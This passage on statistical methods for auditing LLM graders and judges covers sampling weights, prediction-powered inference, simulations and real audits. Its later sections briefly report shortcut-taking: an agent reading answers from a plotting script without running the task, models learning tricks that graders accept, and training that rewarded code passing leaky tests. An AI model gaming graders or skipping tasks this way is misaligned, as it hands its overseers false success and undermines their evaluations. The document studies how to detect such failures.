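In an adaptive audit, the auditor may also be tempted to stop as soon as the interval looks narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval assumes a number of labels fixed in advance, and repeated checking makes it miss the true value more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs intervals that account for repeated checking. The auditor places an imaginary bet against every candidate value, each with a starting stake of 1. The bet against the true value is fair, so its stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The interval at any moment consists of the candidates whose stakes are still below 20, and it covers the true value at all times with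 at least 95% probability. The method estimates an average, so it suits precision, which is the average correctness of accepted outputs. Recall is a ratio of two unknown totals, so estimating it would require an extension.

### A separate random choice for each output

Sampling with replacement can pick the same output twice, and a second label from a consistent judge adds no information. It also can't guarantee that an important output gets a label. Yilmaz and colleagues propose Poisson sampling instead, in which the auditor independently includes each output *i* with probability *b<sub>i</sub>*. Each audited output has weight 1/*b<sub>i</sub>*. The best *b<sub>i</sub>* is again proportional to *h<sub>i</sub>*, except that no probability may exceed 1.

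Suppose an auditor has a log of 500 outputs and a budget of 150 labels, and 100 of the outputs have *h* = 0.6 while the other 400 have *h* = 0.05. Sampling strictly in proportion to *h* would give each of the 100 a probability of 1.125, so the auditor labels all of them and 50 of the other 400 at random. Each of those 50 then counts as 8 outputs. If the auditor instead made 150 draws with replacement, in proportion to *h*, each of the 100 outputs with *h* = 0.6 would have a 32% chance of never being drawn.

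Yilmaz and colleagues prove that Poisson sampling has the lower expected error, but the advantage is negligible when the auditor labels a tiny share of the log. In the running example, 400 labels among 100,000 outputs leave every probability far below 1. Poisson sampling is inconvenient because the number of labels varies. An audit planned for 400 labels would use about 360 to 440 of them 95% of the time, so an auditor with a strict budget would have to plan for slightly fewer.

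### Small probabilities and large weights

In the previous section's best division for recall, each label on an unflagged output counts as about 337 outputs, so a single correct one lowers the recall estimate by about four points. Sampling each output with its own probability can produce far larger weights.

Suppose the second grader gives 50,000 of the unflagged outputs a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, although 100 of them are correct. Its estimates for all other outputs match the true shares. With the best sampling probabilities for estimating recall, only about 2.5 of the 400 draws come from these 50,000 outputs, and each counts as about 20,300 outputs. In 199 audits out of 200, the auditor draws none of the 100 correct outputs. Estimated recall is then about 69%, close to the true 67.8%, with a reported standard error of under 5 points. In the remaining audit, the auditor draws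 one of them, and estimated recall falls to about 15%. The true standard error, which includes this rare case, is 17 points.

A uniform floor reduces the problem without adding bias to the estimated totals. If one draw in ten is uniform, no weight can exceed 100,000/(400 × 0.1) = 2,500. About 22 draws fall on the 50,000 outputs, and the standard error falls from 17 to 7.3 points. A share *ε* of uniform draws can raise the variance by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *ε*), so at 10% the standard error rises by no more than about 5%, even when the second grader's scores are perfect.

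Yilmaz and colleagues use a different safeguard, pulling every estimated chance towards one half by replacing *p* with 0.9*p* + 0.05. In this example the standard error is again about 7.3 points. If the scores are accurate, this adjustment increases the standard error more than the uniform floor does, raising it from 6.1 points to 7.3 in the three-level example. Because so few rejected outputs in the log are correct, giving each at least a 5% chance assigns too many labels to the unflagged ones.

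The auditor could instead cap the weights. With a cap of 2,500, drawing an overlooked output with a weight of 20,300 would lower estimated recall to 48% instead of 15%. But the 100 overlooked outputs would then count, on average, as only about 12. The cap can only lower the estimated number of correct outputs that the grader rejected, so it biases estimated recall upwards. A larger budget reduces this bias because more draws mean smaller weights, so the cap applies less often.

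Poms and colleagues deliberately accept this kind of bias. They draw only from the highest-scored items, up to a limit that they raise with each batch, and argue that the lower variance far outweighs the missed positives. This may be right for a classifier that ranks well, but the approach is riskier in an audit of a grader, which is partly meant to find correct outputs that an automatic check missed.

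The effective sample size is a quick check on uneven weights:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of labels if all weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight dominates. For recall, the sums include only the weights of correct outputs. The equal split of 200 accepted and 200 rejected outputs finds 164 correct ones on average, but 4 of them have weights of 475 and the rest have weights of 25, so the effective sample size is about 35. The best three-way division finds only 68 correct outputs, but its effective sample size is about 52.

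Poms and colleagues also use the effective sample size to correct their variance estimate, which they multiply by 1/(1 − 1/effective sample size). This doubles the estimate at an effective sample size of 2 and raises it by about 2% at 52.

The check covers only outputs that the auditor has drawn. In the example with the overconfident second grader, the effective sample size is about 108 in the 199 audits without a surprise, which looks safe, and below 2 in the one audit with a surprise. The auditor should therefore also look at the largest weight that any output in the log could receive, which is known before labeling begins.

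The danger is smaller for precision. The probabilities for two accepted outputs can differ by a factor of at most *P*/(1 − *P*), or its inverse if *P* is below one half. This factor is 4 at a precision of 80%, so even a badly wrong score can't produce an extreme weight, but it rises to 99 at a precision of 99%.

### Why checking the most suspicious outputs gives no rate

Labeling only the outputs that look most suspicious, instead of drawing a random sample, finds errors quickly but can't measure precision or recall, because all other outputs have an inclusion probability of zero.

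Suppose the auditor ranks the 5,000 accepted outputs by suspicion, labels the top 200 and finds 150 wrong. These labels don't determine how many of the other 4,800 are wrong. Precision is 97% if all of those are correct and 1% if all are wrong. The auditor could narrow this range by assuming that the ranking is good, but then the result would depend on the second grader instead of the labels.

To make the audit valid, the auditor can label all of the 200 most suspicious outputs, giving each a weight of 1, and draw another 200 at random from the remaining 4,800, giving each a weight of 24. Every accepted output then has a known, positive inclusion probability. If the ranking is good, few of the remaining outputs are wrong and the estimate is precise. A bad ranking leaves more errors among the remaining outputs, which the auditor can detect from the random sample.

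### Starting from the second grader's total

So far the second grader's scores have only decided which outputs the auditor labels. They can also enter the estimate itself. The difference estimator, an old idea from survey sampling, starts with the second grader's prediction for the whole log and uses the audit to correct it. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the second grader's estimate that output *i* is correct, *y<sub>i</sub>* the audit label (1 for correct) and *π<sub>i</sub>* the inclusion probability, then

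estimated number correct = sum over all outputs of *s<sub>i</sub>* + sum over audited outputs of (*y<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>*) / *π<sub>i</sub>*

The second sum is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the second grader's total error. On average it equals the true total of *y<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>*, so the scores cancel and the overall estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the scores are. The variance of the overall estimate depends on how far the scores are from the labels, rather than on how much the labels vary.

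Suppose the second grader had scored each of the 4,000 flagged outputs separately. It gave 1,600 of them a score of 0.9, and 1,400 of these are correct. It gave the other 2,400 a score of 0.1, and 100 of these are correct. The scores add up to 1,680, which is 180 more than the number of correct outputs. If an auditor labeled 87 flagged outputs at random, the labels would be 0.045 lower than the scores on average. Multiplying −0.045 by 4,000 gives the missing correction of −180.

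The standard error of the estimated number of correct flagged outputs is 112 with the scores and 208 without them. Without the scores, the auditor would need about 300 labels to match the standard error that 87 labels give with them. The scores reduce the standard error of recall less, from 5.1 points to 4.7, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged outputs, where the scores don't make unexpected labels any easier to predict.

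Statisticians and machine learning researchers now widely use this correction under the name prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Gao and colleagues explain that the original version and its extensions use predictions to improve the estimate but not to choose which items receive human labels. Later methods do both, and the best sampling probabilities then become proportional to √[*p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)], the standard deviation of the label given everything known about the output beforehand. This is Neyman allocation with every output as its own stratum. Plain importance sampling for recall would prioritize an output that the second grader correctly rates as certain to be right, but these methods rarely need to label it because the prediction already accounts for it.

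For recall, the auditor applies the estimator to accepted and rejected outputs separately and multiplies the spread by 1 − *R* for accepted outputs and by *R* for rejected ones. In the three-level example, using the scores to compute the estimate as well as to draw the sample lowers the standard error from 6.1 points to about 5.3 with the same labels. Adjusting the sampling probabilities to match lowers it to 5.1, the same as the best stratified audit. The lower limit of 2.2 points also disappears, because a perfect second grader would leave no errors to estimate.

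A poor second grader can still make the estimate less precise. If the two scores in the flagged example were swapped, so that the mostly correct outputs scored 0.1 and the mostly wrong ones 0.9, the standard error would be about 361, compared with 208 without scores. The usual remedy is to multiply the scores by a coefficient. A coefficient of 0 gives the plain weighted estimate, and 1 gives the formula above. Gao and colleagues use the labels to determine the coefficient, so scores that are uniformly too high or too low, or stretched, do not reduce precision in a large sample. In their method, the auditor first labels a uniform sample of at least 30 outputs, then starts to favour uncertain ones.

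The difference estimator still needs a floor on the audit probabilities. If the second grader gives a correct output a score near zero, *y<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>* is almost 1, and the estimate jumps by nearly the full weight. Gao and colleagues therefore keep every audit probability above a fixed minimum. They also warn that different language models often make highly correlated errors. In an audit of a model judge, a second model may be most confident about the outputs on which both are wrong, and a sample without a floor would almost never include them.

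## Simulations on data whose true labels are all known

Some of the standard error formulas in the previous sections are large-sample approximations, which become unreliable when an audit finds only a few correct rejected outputs. Many of the examples also assume that the auditor knows the share of correct outputs in each stratum, which a real auditor has to guess. If every item in a dataset already has a trusted label, a simulation can test a sampling method without relying on the approximations or that assumption.

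### How a simulated audit works

The researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Take a fully labelled dataset on which a classifier or a model judge has given its verdicts, and calculate the true value of the measure.
2. Hide all the labels.
3. Run an audit with a fixed budget, revealing a label only when the sampling method draws that item.
4. Record the difference between the audit's estimate and the true value.
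5. Repeat the audit many times with new random draws.

The usual summary is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value. It includes both bias and sampling variation, so for an unbiased method it equals the standard error. Many papers report the mean squared error without taking the root. For an unbiased method, this is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a method with a 30% lower mean squared error is as accurate as the other method would be with about 43% more labels.

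If the errors are roughly normal, an RMSE calculated from *k* simulated audits has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2*k*). That is 1% for 5,000 audits, 2% for 1,000 and 22% for 10.

### Seven test pools, most with rare positives

Marchant and Rubinstein tested their adaptive method on seven pools of items, each with a classifier to audit. Four pools come from entity resolution, where a program decides whether two records describe the same thing. A classifier's "yes" corresponds to a grader's acceptance, and an item whose true label is positive, such as a matching pair of records, corresponds to a correct output. Each audit used 2,000 labels to estimate the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They repeated every audit 1,000 times.

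They compared two versions of their method with four others:

- uniform sampling;
- stratified sampling in proportion to stratum size;
- static importance sampling, which sets the probabilities once from the classifier's scores;
- their own adaptive method from 2017.

The stratified method, the 2017 method and both versions of the new method grouped items into 256 bins by classifier score. The tree version links neighbouring bins as described earlier, and the flat version does not.

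| Pool | Task | Items | Positives | Average positives in 2,000 uniform labels | True F1 | Lowest error for F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| abt-buy | matching records | 53,753 | 50 | 1.9 | 0.595 | new adaptive method |
| amzn-goog | matching records | 676,267 | 200 | 0.6 | 0.282 | new adaptive method, tree version |
| dblp-acm | matching records | 53,946 | 20 | 0.7 | 0.947 | new adaptive method, flat version |
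| restaurant | matching records | 149,747 | 45 | 0.6 | 0.899 | new adaptive method, tree version |
| safedriver | predicting insurance claims | 178,564 | about 6,500 | 73 | 0.100 | new adaptive method, both versions |
| creditcard | detecting fraud | 85,443 | 147 | 3.4 | 0.728 | static importance sampling |
| tweets100k | sentiment of tweets | 20,000 | about 10,000 | 1,005 | 0.770 | no clear winner |

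The fifth column explains most of the results. On dblp-acm, nearly half of uniform samples of 2,000 contain no positives. On abt-buy, uniform and stratified sampling had a mean squared error at least ten times that of the importance sampling methods, so they would need at least ten times as many labels to match them. Uniform sampling did about as well as the importance sampling methods only on tweets100k, the balanced pool.

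Marchant and Rubinstein are inconsistent about which pool was the one where their method did not do best. In their main text, it is dblp-acm. In their appendix, the flat version of their method has the lowest error on dblp-acm, and static importance sampling does best on creditcard, as in the table. Either way, the importance sampling methods did far better than uniform sampling on both pools. The static method could do best if the classifier's scores already match the true frequencies, because the initial sampling probabilities are then close to optimal and adapting them can improve them only a little. The new method usually converged faster than the 2017 one, and the tree version tended to do better than the flat one.

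Stratified sampling did poorly in this comparison, but it drew from each bin in proportion to the bin's size, so on average it labeled as many items from each bin as a uniform sample would. An auditor who used Neyman's rule would sample the bins with likely positives far more heavily. These simulations are therefore evidence against proportional allocation for rare cases, but not against stratified sampling in general. In the running example, a stratified audit with the best allocation of labels had a lower standard error for recall than plain importance sampling did.

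Marchant and Rubinstein also estimated precision–recall curves, which show precision and recall at every threshold a classifier could use. Developers need such a curve to choose a threshold for a model judge that outputs a score. With 5,000 labels on abt-buy and dblp-acm, the importance sampling methods had a mean squared error 10 to 100 times lower than uniform or stratified sampling. On abt-buy, curves from 5,000 uniformly sampled labels varied so much between audits that they were useless for choosing a threshold. Adapting the sampling probabilities helped less here than for F1, perhaps because the sample has to serve many thresholds at once.

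### Smaller gains when the target is accuracy

The same study repeated the comparison for accuracy with 1,000 labels, leaving out the 2017 method because it can't estimate accuracy. The gains were generally smaller, although the error still fell by a factor of ten or more on abt-buy, dblp-acm and restaurant.

Even that factor can matter little in practice. The published F1 and number of positives for dblp-acm imply that its classifier makes only two mistakes in 53,946 pairs. A uniform sample of 1,000 would estimate its accuracy of 99.996% with a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points, which few auditors would bother to reduce. The same sample would contain neither mistake 96% of the time, so it would provide almost no information about recall, which is 90% on this pool because both mistakes are missed matches.

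Choi and colleagues recently ran a test that estimated only accuracy. They used GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark; 80.54% of the answers were correct. They formed up to five strata from the model's stated confidence, then simulated 5,000 audits for each budget and each way of dividing it among the strata. The table gives their errors for 200 labels. The row for simple random sampling and the last column are calculated from the standard formula.

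| Division of 200 labels | RMSE (percentage points) | Simple random labels needed for the same error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal number per stratum | 4.56 | about 75 |
| Simple random sample, no strata | 2.8 | 200 |
| In proportion to stratum size | 2.46 | about 250 |
| Neyman's rule with the true shares | 2.41 | about 260 |

The best possible division needs only about 60 fewer labels than a simple random sample, and an equal division needs about 125 more. The average error was close to zero for every division, as theory predicts, so the divisions differ only in precision.

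The gain is small because accuracy depends on every answer equally. Proportional sampling removes the part of the variance that comes from differences between strata. That part was about a fifth of the total here, because even the confident answers included many wrong ones. Neyman's rule improves on proportional sampling only if the standard deviation differs greatly between strata. The standard deviation is 0.49 in a stratum with 60% correct answers and 0.30 in one with 90%, so the rule would sample the first only 1.6 times as heavily.

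Splitting the labels equally between strata helped in the running example because precision depends only on accepted outputs, which are 5% of the log. It made the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy worse, because it took labels away from the stratum that contains most of the answers. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern on 1,000 questions with images from MMMU-Pro, with more variation between audits at small budgets.

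They also checked Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance of a large error without assuming how often the model is right. With 200 labels allocated in proportion to stratum size, the inequality implies that the chance of an error of 5 points or more is at most 2*e*<sup>−1</sup>, or 74%. The simulated RMSE of 2.46 points suggests the actual chance is about 4%. The limit held in all their simulations with fixed divisions, but an auditor who relied on it would need about 740 labels to bring it down to 5%.

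### Adding a second model's judgements

A second model can judge every output, and the difference estimator from the previous section uses a few trusted labels to correct those judgements. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines this correction with strata. The method estimates a separate coefficient for each stratum, so it can rely on the second model where that model is accurate and ignore it elsewhere.

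They first tested the stratified method on artificial data with two equal strata, 10,000 predictions and at least 1,000 repeats. When the second model was equally good in both strata, the method did no better than the unstratified version. When the model's bias or noise differed between the strata, the method gave much narrower intervals.

Their tests on real data estimated three averages, each with 1,000 repeats and ten strata based on the second model's own score. The figures below are the largest reductions they highlight in confidence interval width, compared with using human labels alone.

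| Data | Quantity estimated | Unstratified correction | Stratified correction |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Seahorse, 2,727 summaries | share fully supported by the source document | 10% | 20% |
| AttributedQA, 1,000 human-labelled and 3,000 model-scored answers | share correct and supported by the cited document | 20% | 30% |
| Galaxy, 16,743 images | share of galaxies that are spiral | 25% | 35% |

On Seahorse, Fisch and colleagues report that 300 human labels with the stratified method gave about as narrow an interval as 600 without it. An interval 20% narrower is equivalent to only about 1.6 times as many labels, so the saving probably depends on how many labels are used. On Galaxy, dividing the labels according to the second model's confidence narrowed the interval by 10 percentage points more than proportional division did. All three quantities are averages over a whole dataset. In an audit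 of a grader, the closest equivalent is precision, the average correctness of accepted outputs.

Estimates of the coefficients can be unreliable when there are few labels. With ten strata and 100 labels, there are about ten labels for each coefficient. Choi and colleagues cite later studies in which estimating the coefficients added substantial uncertainty.

Shen and colleagues accept a little bias to cope with the shortage of labels. They use the trusted labels to find 75% credible intervals for the judge's true positive rate and false positive rate. They then choose the failure rate and the two judge rates that make all the data most likely, keeping the judge rates inside their intervals. The stratified version does this separately in each confidence bin.

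On Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, they estimated the error rate of a small language model that flags toxic comments. On SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, they estimated how often the model Alpaca-7B gives unsafe answers. Without strata, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% on each dataset compared with other unstratified methods. With strata, the reduction was up to about 23% on Jigsaw and over 30% on SafeRLHF. The comparison included the stratified method of Fisch and colleagues. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

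The advantage should shrink as the number of labels grows. Shen and colleagues prove, for the simpler case where the two judge rates are fixed at assumed values, that any error in those values causes a bias that more data does not remove. The less restricted method therefore does better eventually. They also show that when failures are rare, the estimate is most sensitive to the assumed false positive rate. With a failure rate of 2%, an error of one point in the false positive rate shifts the estimate 49 times as far as an error of one point in the true positive rate. The estimate would be just as sensitive if an auditor used this method on the example's rejected outputs, of which 2% are correct.

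How the auditor combines the labels with the judge's verdicts can matter more than how good the judge is. Choi and colleagues examined a simple correction that uses human labels only to measure the judge's two error rates, then calculates the model's accuracy from those rates and the judge's overall acceptance rate. They tried 56 pairings of eight models on MMLU-Pro, with 413,562 judgements in total. The correction needed fewer human labels than directly labelling a random sample of answers in only 6 of these pairings, even if the judge's verdicts cost nothing. On MMMU-Pro, it did not need fewer in any pairing.

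GPT-5.5 as a judge on MMMU-Pro accepted 84.4% of correct answers but also 40.2% of wrong ones. If half of all answers were correct, the plain correction would need about 3.7 times as many human labels as direct labelling. With the same judge, the less restricted methods, including the prediction-powered one, would need up to 21% fewer human labels than direct labelling, according to a formula from Shen and colleagues. Unlike the plain correction, those methods also use the human labels as direct evidence of how many answers are correct.

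Gao and colleagues tested their adaptive method, whose intervals stay valid under repeated checking, on three datasets: Chatbot Arena (people's choices of the better of two chatbot answers), AllSides (the political leaning of news articles), and Misinfo (misinformation in news). On Chatbot Arena, their method needed about 870 labels on average to estimate the average human label to within 5 points, 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed by the best competing method.

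However, being able to stop at any time requires more labels. An ordinary 95% interval of the same width, with the sample size fixed in advance, needs at most 385 randomly chosen labels and no model judgements. An auditor with a fixed budget does better with the ordinary interval.

### A case where strata increased the number of labels

Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, simulated a task close to auditing a model grader. The auditor estimates how well a language model's ratings of documents' relevance to search queries agree with human ratings. They used three public test collections with human ratings, three open models as judges, and 10 repeats. They drew labels one at a time, in proportion to stratum size, until the 95% interval extended no more than 0.05 on either side of the estimate, and counted how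 many labels this took.

They estimated the mean absolute error and Cohen's kappa. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's and the human's ratings on a scale with three or four levels. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The table shows the average number of labels for one collection, Robust 2004, with one stratum for each of the three ratings the model could give.

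| Judge | Mean absolute error: random sample | Mean absolute error: strata | Kappa: random sample | Kappa: strata |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B | 451 | 337 | 1,298 | 1,782 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,045 | 246 | 956 | 1,282 |
| Qwen3 30B | 824 | 257 | 950 | 1,512 |

For the mean absolute error, the strata saved between 25% and 76% of the labels. The largest saving in the study was 86%, for Qwen3, where 115 labels replaced 824. It came from strata that also used the probability the model gave to its own rating. This figure is rough because it comes from 10 repeats, and checking an ordinary interval after every label makes it less reliable. On the other two collections, strata by rating saved between 12% and 51%.

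For kappa on Robust 2004, stratified sampling needed more labels than simple random sampling and was less accurate. With Qwen3 as the judge and three strata, the stratified estimates averaged 0.130 when the true kappa was 0.211, while simple random sampling averaged 0.217. The average error of 0.08 exceeds the 0.05 margin that the procedure was meant to ensure, and is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 10 repeats. The formula for the estimate or its interval must therefore have failed on these data.

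Merlo and colleagues blame the unbalanced strata, since the model had rated over 85% of the documents irrelevant. Their formula for kappa needs a good number of labels from every stratum, and proportional sampling takes few from the small ones. A log in which the grader rejects 95% of outputs is even more unbalanced. On the two more balanced collections, stratifying by rating level reduced the number of labels needed to estimate kappa by up to 20%.

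Of the single predictors the study tested, the model's rating itself best predicted whether that rating was right, for all three models on all three collections. On a scale where 0 means no predictive value, the rating scored between 0.21 and 0.62, while the probability the model gave to its own rating scored between 0.03 and 0.26. This supports basing strata mainly on the rating, with the model's confidence as a possible refinement.

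### What these simulations leave out

A simulated audit takes the dataset's labels as the truth, so it can't show the effect of mistakes by the people who label. Marchant and Rubinstein had one label for each item and treated it as certain, and Choi and colleagues list human errors among the things that their study does not fully model. They do give a formula for the effect. If a labeller marks a share *s* of correct outputs and a share *a* of wrong ones as correct, then in a group where a share *θ* is truly correct, the audit will on average find

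share marked correct = *sθ* + *a*(1 − *θ*)

A few labelling errors hardly change estimated overall accuracy, but they can bias estimated recall substantially. If labellers mislabelled 1% of correct outputs and 1% of wrong ones, the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy would fall from 80.5% to 79.9%. In the running example, the same error rate would lead labellers to mark 931 of the 93,100 wrong rejected outputs as correct. The estimated number of correct rejected outputs would rise from 1,900 to about 2,800, and estimated recall would fall from 67.8% to 58.5%. This 9-point bias is larger than the 5.1-point standard error of the best stratified audit, and collecting more labels would not reduce it.

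The auditor can reverse the formula if both error rates are known, but someone has to measure them. Suppose an expert panel finds 300 outputs that are certainly wrong and checks how often the labellers mark them as correct. If the labellers' true rate is 1%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.6 points. That error alone makes the corrected recall uncertain by about 6 points, however many outputs the auditor labels.

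Simulations on existing datasets also leave out the effect of training. The product records, tweets and exam answers did not come from a model rewarded for satisfying the classifier under test. Fisch and colleagues note that automatic raters can become substantially worse when developers tune a model to raise its scores. After such training, random sampling with the right weights still gives valid totals on a frozen log. But the reduction in labels seen in the simulations may disappear, because the second model's scores or the old strata may no longer separate good outputs from bad.

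The earlier example, with 2,000 accepted outputs from mathematics and 3,000 from programming, illustrates the loss. Precision was 99% in mathematics, so Neyman's rule put only 50 of 400 labels there, and the standard error of overall precision was 1.6 points. Suppose the model then learns a trick that the mathematics grader accepts, and precision in mathematics drops to 70%. An auditor who keeps the same division of labels gets a standard error of 3.0 points, worse than the 2.3 points from a simple random sample of accepted outputs.

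## Audits of graders in use

An audit of a grader in use, unlike a simulated audit, has no known true value to compare its estimate with. Its usefulness therefore depends on which outputs were labeled and how reliable the labels are. Recent audits of graders and benchmarks differ widely in both, and several support a narrower claim than their headline figures suggest.

### Scanners that flag flawed benchmark transcripts

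The audit closest to the stratified design of the earlier sections is the July 2026 study by Mohl and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The graders here are scanners, which are language models that read the record of an AI agent's attempt at a benchmark task and look for signs that the benchmark itself is flawed. They look for four flaws:

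- ground truth access, where the agent can find the answer without doing the task;
- answer format ambiguity, where unstated requirements can make a correct answer fail;
- guessing vulnerability, where the set of plausible answers is small;
- tool failure, where broken software causes the agent to fail.

In one example, GPT-5.4 was supposed to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. It read the labels in the plotting script and never ran the scripts.

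Scanners and human reviewers both rated each transcript from 0 to 3, and a rating of 2 or more counted as a flaw. Flagging a transcript corresponds to accepting an output, and a transcript that really has the flaw corresponds to a correct output. Because flaws were rare, Mohl and colleagues sampled flagged and unflagged transcripts separately within each benchmark, aiming for 25 of each, and then applied Horvitz–Thompson weights. The table gives the results for the GPT-5.4 scanners. The paper's term for recall is "sensitivity".

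| Flaw | Transcripts labelled | Confirmed flaws | Caught by the scanner | Recall, unweighted | Recall, weighted (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ground truth access | 333 of 1,081 | 62 | 52 | 84% | 70% (58–84%) |
| Answer format ambiguity | 163 of 895 | 20 | 14 | 70% | 25% (13–51%) |
| Guessing vulnerability | 79 of 256 | 19 | 18 | 95% | 93% (80–100%) |
| Tool failure | 167 of 895 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 74% (42–100%) |

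The second row shows how much the weights can matter. The reviewers confirmed an ambiguous answer format in 20 transcripts, and the scanner had caught 14 of them. But each missed transcript represented about seven times as many transcripts as each caught one, so the scanner caught only about a quarter of these flaws in the full set. Weighting barely changed precision, which was 39% either way for ground truth access.

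The scanners built on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had recalls of 42% (33–53%) for ground truth access, 45% (27–70%) for answer format, 44% (29–64%) for guessing and 17% (0–46%) for tool failure. Recall for answer format rose to 61%, with a precision of 30%, when a transcript counted as flagged if either model flagged it.

The intervals are wide because the sample contained few confirmed flaws. Mohl and colleagues had calculated that they needed about 100 for each scanner to estimate a recall of 85% to within about 8.5 points. If one in ten transcripts were flawed, finding that many by random sampling would mean reading about 1,000 transcripts. Even with stratification, they found at most 62 for any scanner. For tool failure, the reviewers found only one flaw that the GPT-5.4 scanner had missed. A bootstrap resample leaves out any particular transcript more than a third of the time,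 and without that one the estimated recall is 100%, so the interval extends to 100%.

Stratifying by flag appears to have improved the estimate of precision but not the estimate of recall. The published rates for ground truth access imply that the scanner flagged about 23% of the transcripts and that about 13% had the flaw. A uniform sample of 333 would have contained about 43 flawed transcripts, 30 of them caught and 13 missed. The actual sample contained 52 caught and 10 missed, so it had more of the caught flaws, whose number was already better known, and slightly fewer of the missed ones. If all the benchmarks are treated as one pool, the formulas in the earlier sections give a standard error for recall of about 6.8 points with the design used and 6.4 with a reweighted uniform sample of the same size. For precision, the standard error is about 4.2 points with the design used and 5.6 with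 the uniform sample.

The scanner flagged only about 4% of transcripts for answer format ambiguity. By the same calculation, the stratified design reduced the standard error of recall from roughly 12 points to 9, because a uniform sample would have included only about seven flagged transcripts.

The test set labels also have a weakness, because reviewers could see the scanners' output while they graded. They didn't simply accept it, since they rejected 81 of the 133 ground truth access flags that they checked. But some flaws were difficult or impossible to find without the scanner's help, which reviewers didn't have on unflagged transcripts. Flaws that both the scanner and the reviewer missed are absent from the count of missed flaws, which makes recall look too high. While developing the scanners, the reviewers graded a separate set of transcripts without seeing any scanner output. The GPT-5.4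 scanner's recall for ground truth access was 53% (39–69%) on that set and 70% on the test set. The Sonnet scanner's recall, however, was higher on the separate set, at 47% compared with 42% on the test set. The two sets also used different benchmarks, so the size of the bias is unknown.

This audit supports estimates of each scanner's precision and recall on the pooled test transcripts, measured against reviewers who were not blind. It doesn't support separate estimates for each benchmark, which had at most about 50 labels.

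The scanners' recall also affects how many transcripts they need to read. Mohl and colleagues estimated that if a scanner reads about 120 transcripts and finds no violations, fewer than 5% of transcripts contain one, assuming the scanner catches half of all violations. At the 25% recall measured for answer format, the same conclusion would require about 240 transcripts, or about 460 at the lower end of the interval.

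### A stronger test suite that was often wrong

An auditor can avoid human labels by using a stricter automatic check, and for code the obvious choice is a longer test suite. The July 2026 paper *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* shows what happens when the auditor treats the longer suite's results as correct.

The study trained small language models on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about 3 tests each. A related project, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task. In one set of training runs, the study rewarded programs for passing the original tests and then ran the extra tests too. For its main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, 2,821 programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, making them false positives by the standard of the longer suite.

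The study then audited every one of the 2,821 and found that 1,342, or 47.6%, were truly wrong. The other failures had four causes that were not the model's fault:

- the extra tests rejected correct code;
- a test used an input that the task's own rules exclude;
- the program followed a different convention from the reference solution;
- the program hit a time or memory limit.

Treating the extra tests as ground truth would have more than doubled the number of wrong acceptances. The problem also occurs outside MBPP. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of agentic coding benchmarks in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference fix.

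The study reached the 47.6% figure after several attempts. It began with a blind check by hand of 24 sampled programs, but abandoned it when 8 of the judgements turned out to depend on the tests rather than the program. A replacement check of 20 programs labelled as wrong also failed, because evidence overturned 6 of the labels. The study then replaced sampling with explicit rules, written task by task, for deciding when a failure was not the program's fault. As the rules accumulated, the share of programs counted as truly wrong fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6%.

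Each new rule could only reduce the number of programs counted as buggy, so the revisions could weaken the study's claim that training rewarded real bugs but not exaggerate it. The figure therefore depends partly on when the revisions stopped, and another round might have lowered it further.

The 95% interval for the share is 36.4% to 60.5%. Treating the 2,821 programs as independent would give 47.6% plus or minus 1.8 points, a much narrower interval, because it ignores clustering by task. The variance inflation is about 43, so the 2,821 labels carry about as much information about new tasks as 66 independent ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar pattern among answer checkers, whose failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight attempts at the same prompt, though shared difficulty may explain part of that correlation.

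The wide interval, about ±12 points, applies to tasks outside the log. The audit has no sampling error for the 2,821 programs in the log, because it covered all of them. If the auditors had labelled a random 400 instead, the interval would have been about ±4.5 points for the log and ±13 points for new tasks. Labelling the other 2,421 programs therefore barely narrowed the interval for new tasks, and narrowing it much further would have required more tasks.

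The clustering also makes the weights important. When the study calculated the share for each task and averaged over tasks, the result was 81%, not 47.6%, so a few tasks must have produced many programs that the extra tests rejected unfairly. An auditor who drew one program from each task without weighting it by the number of programs it represented would have gotten an estimate close to 81%.

Two other small models gave shares of 45.4% and 62.8%. Their 90% intervals, 43.2–47.5% and 61.8–63.8%, are far narrower than the main model's but not comparable with it, because they measure only the variation between five training runs on the same tasks.

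The audit mainly measures what share of the extra tests' rejections were deserved, but it also puts an upper limit on the original tests' precision. The paper reports in one place that 8.8% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and in another that about 15% did. If nearly half of those failures were deserved, at least 4% to 7% of rewarded programs were wrong, so precision was at most 93% to 96%. It could be lower, because nobody checked the programs that passed both suites. The audit doesn't measure recall, because the auditors left out programs that the original tests rejected.

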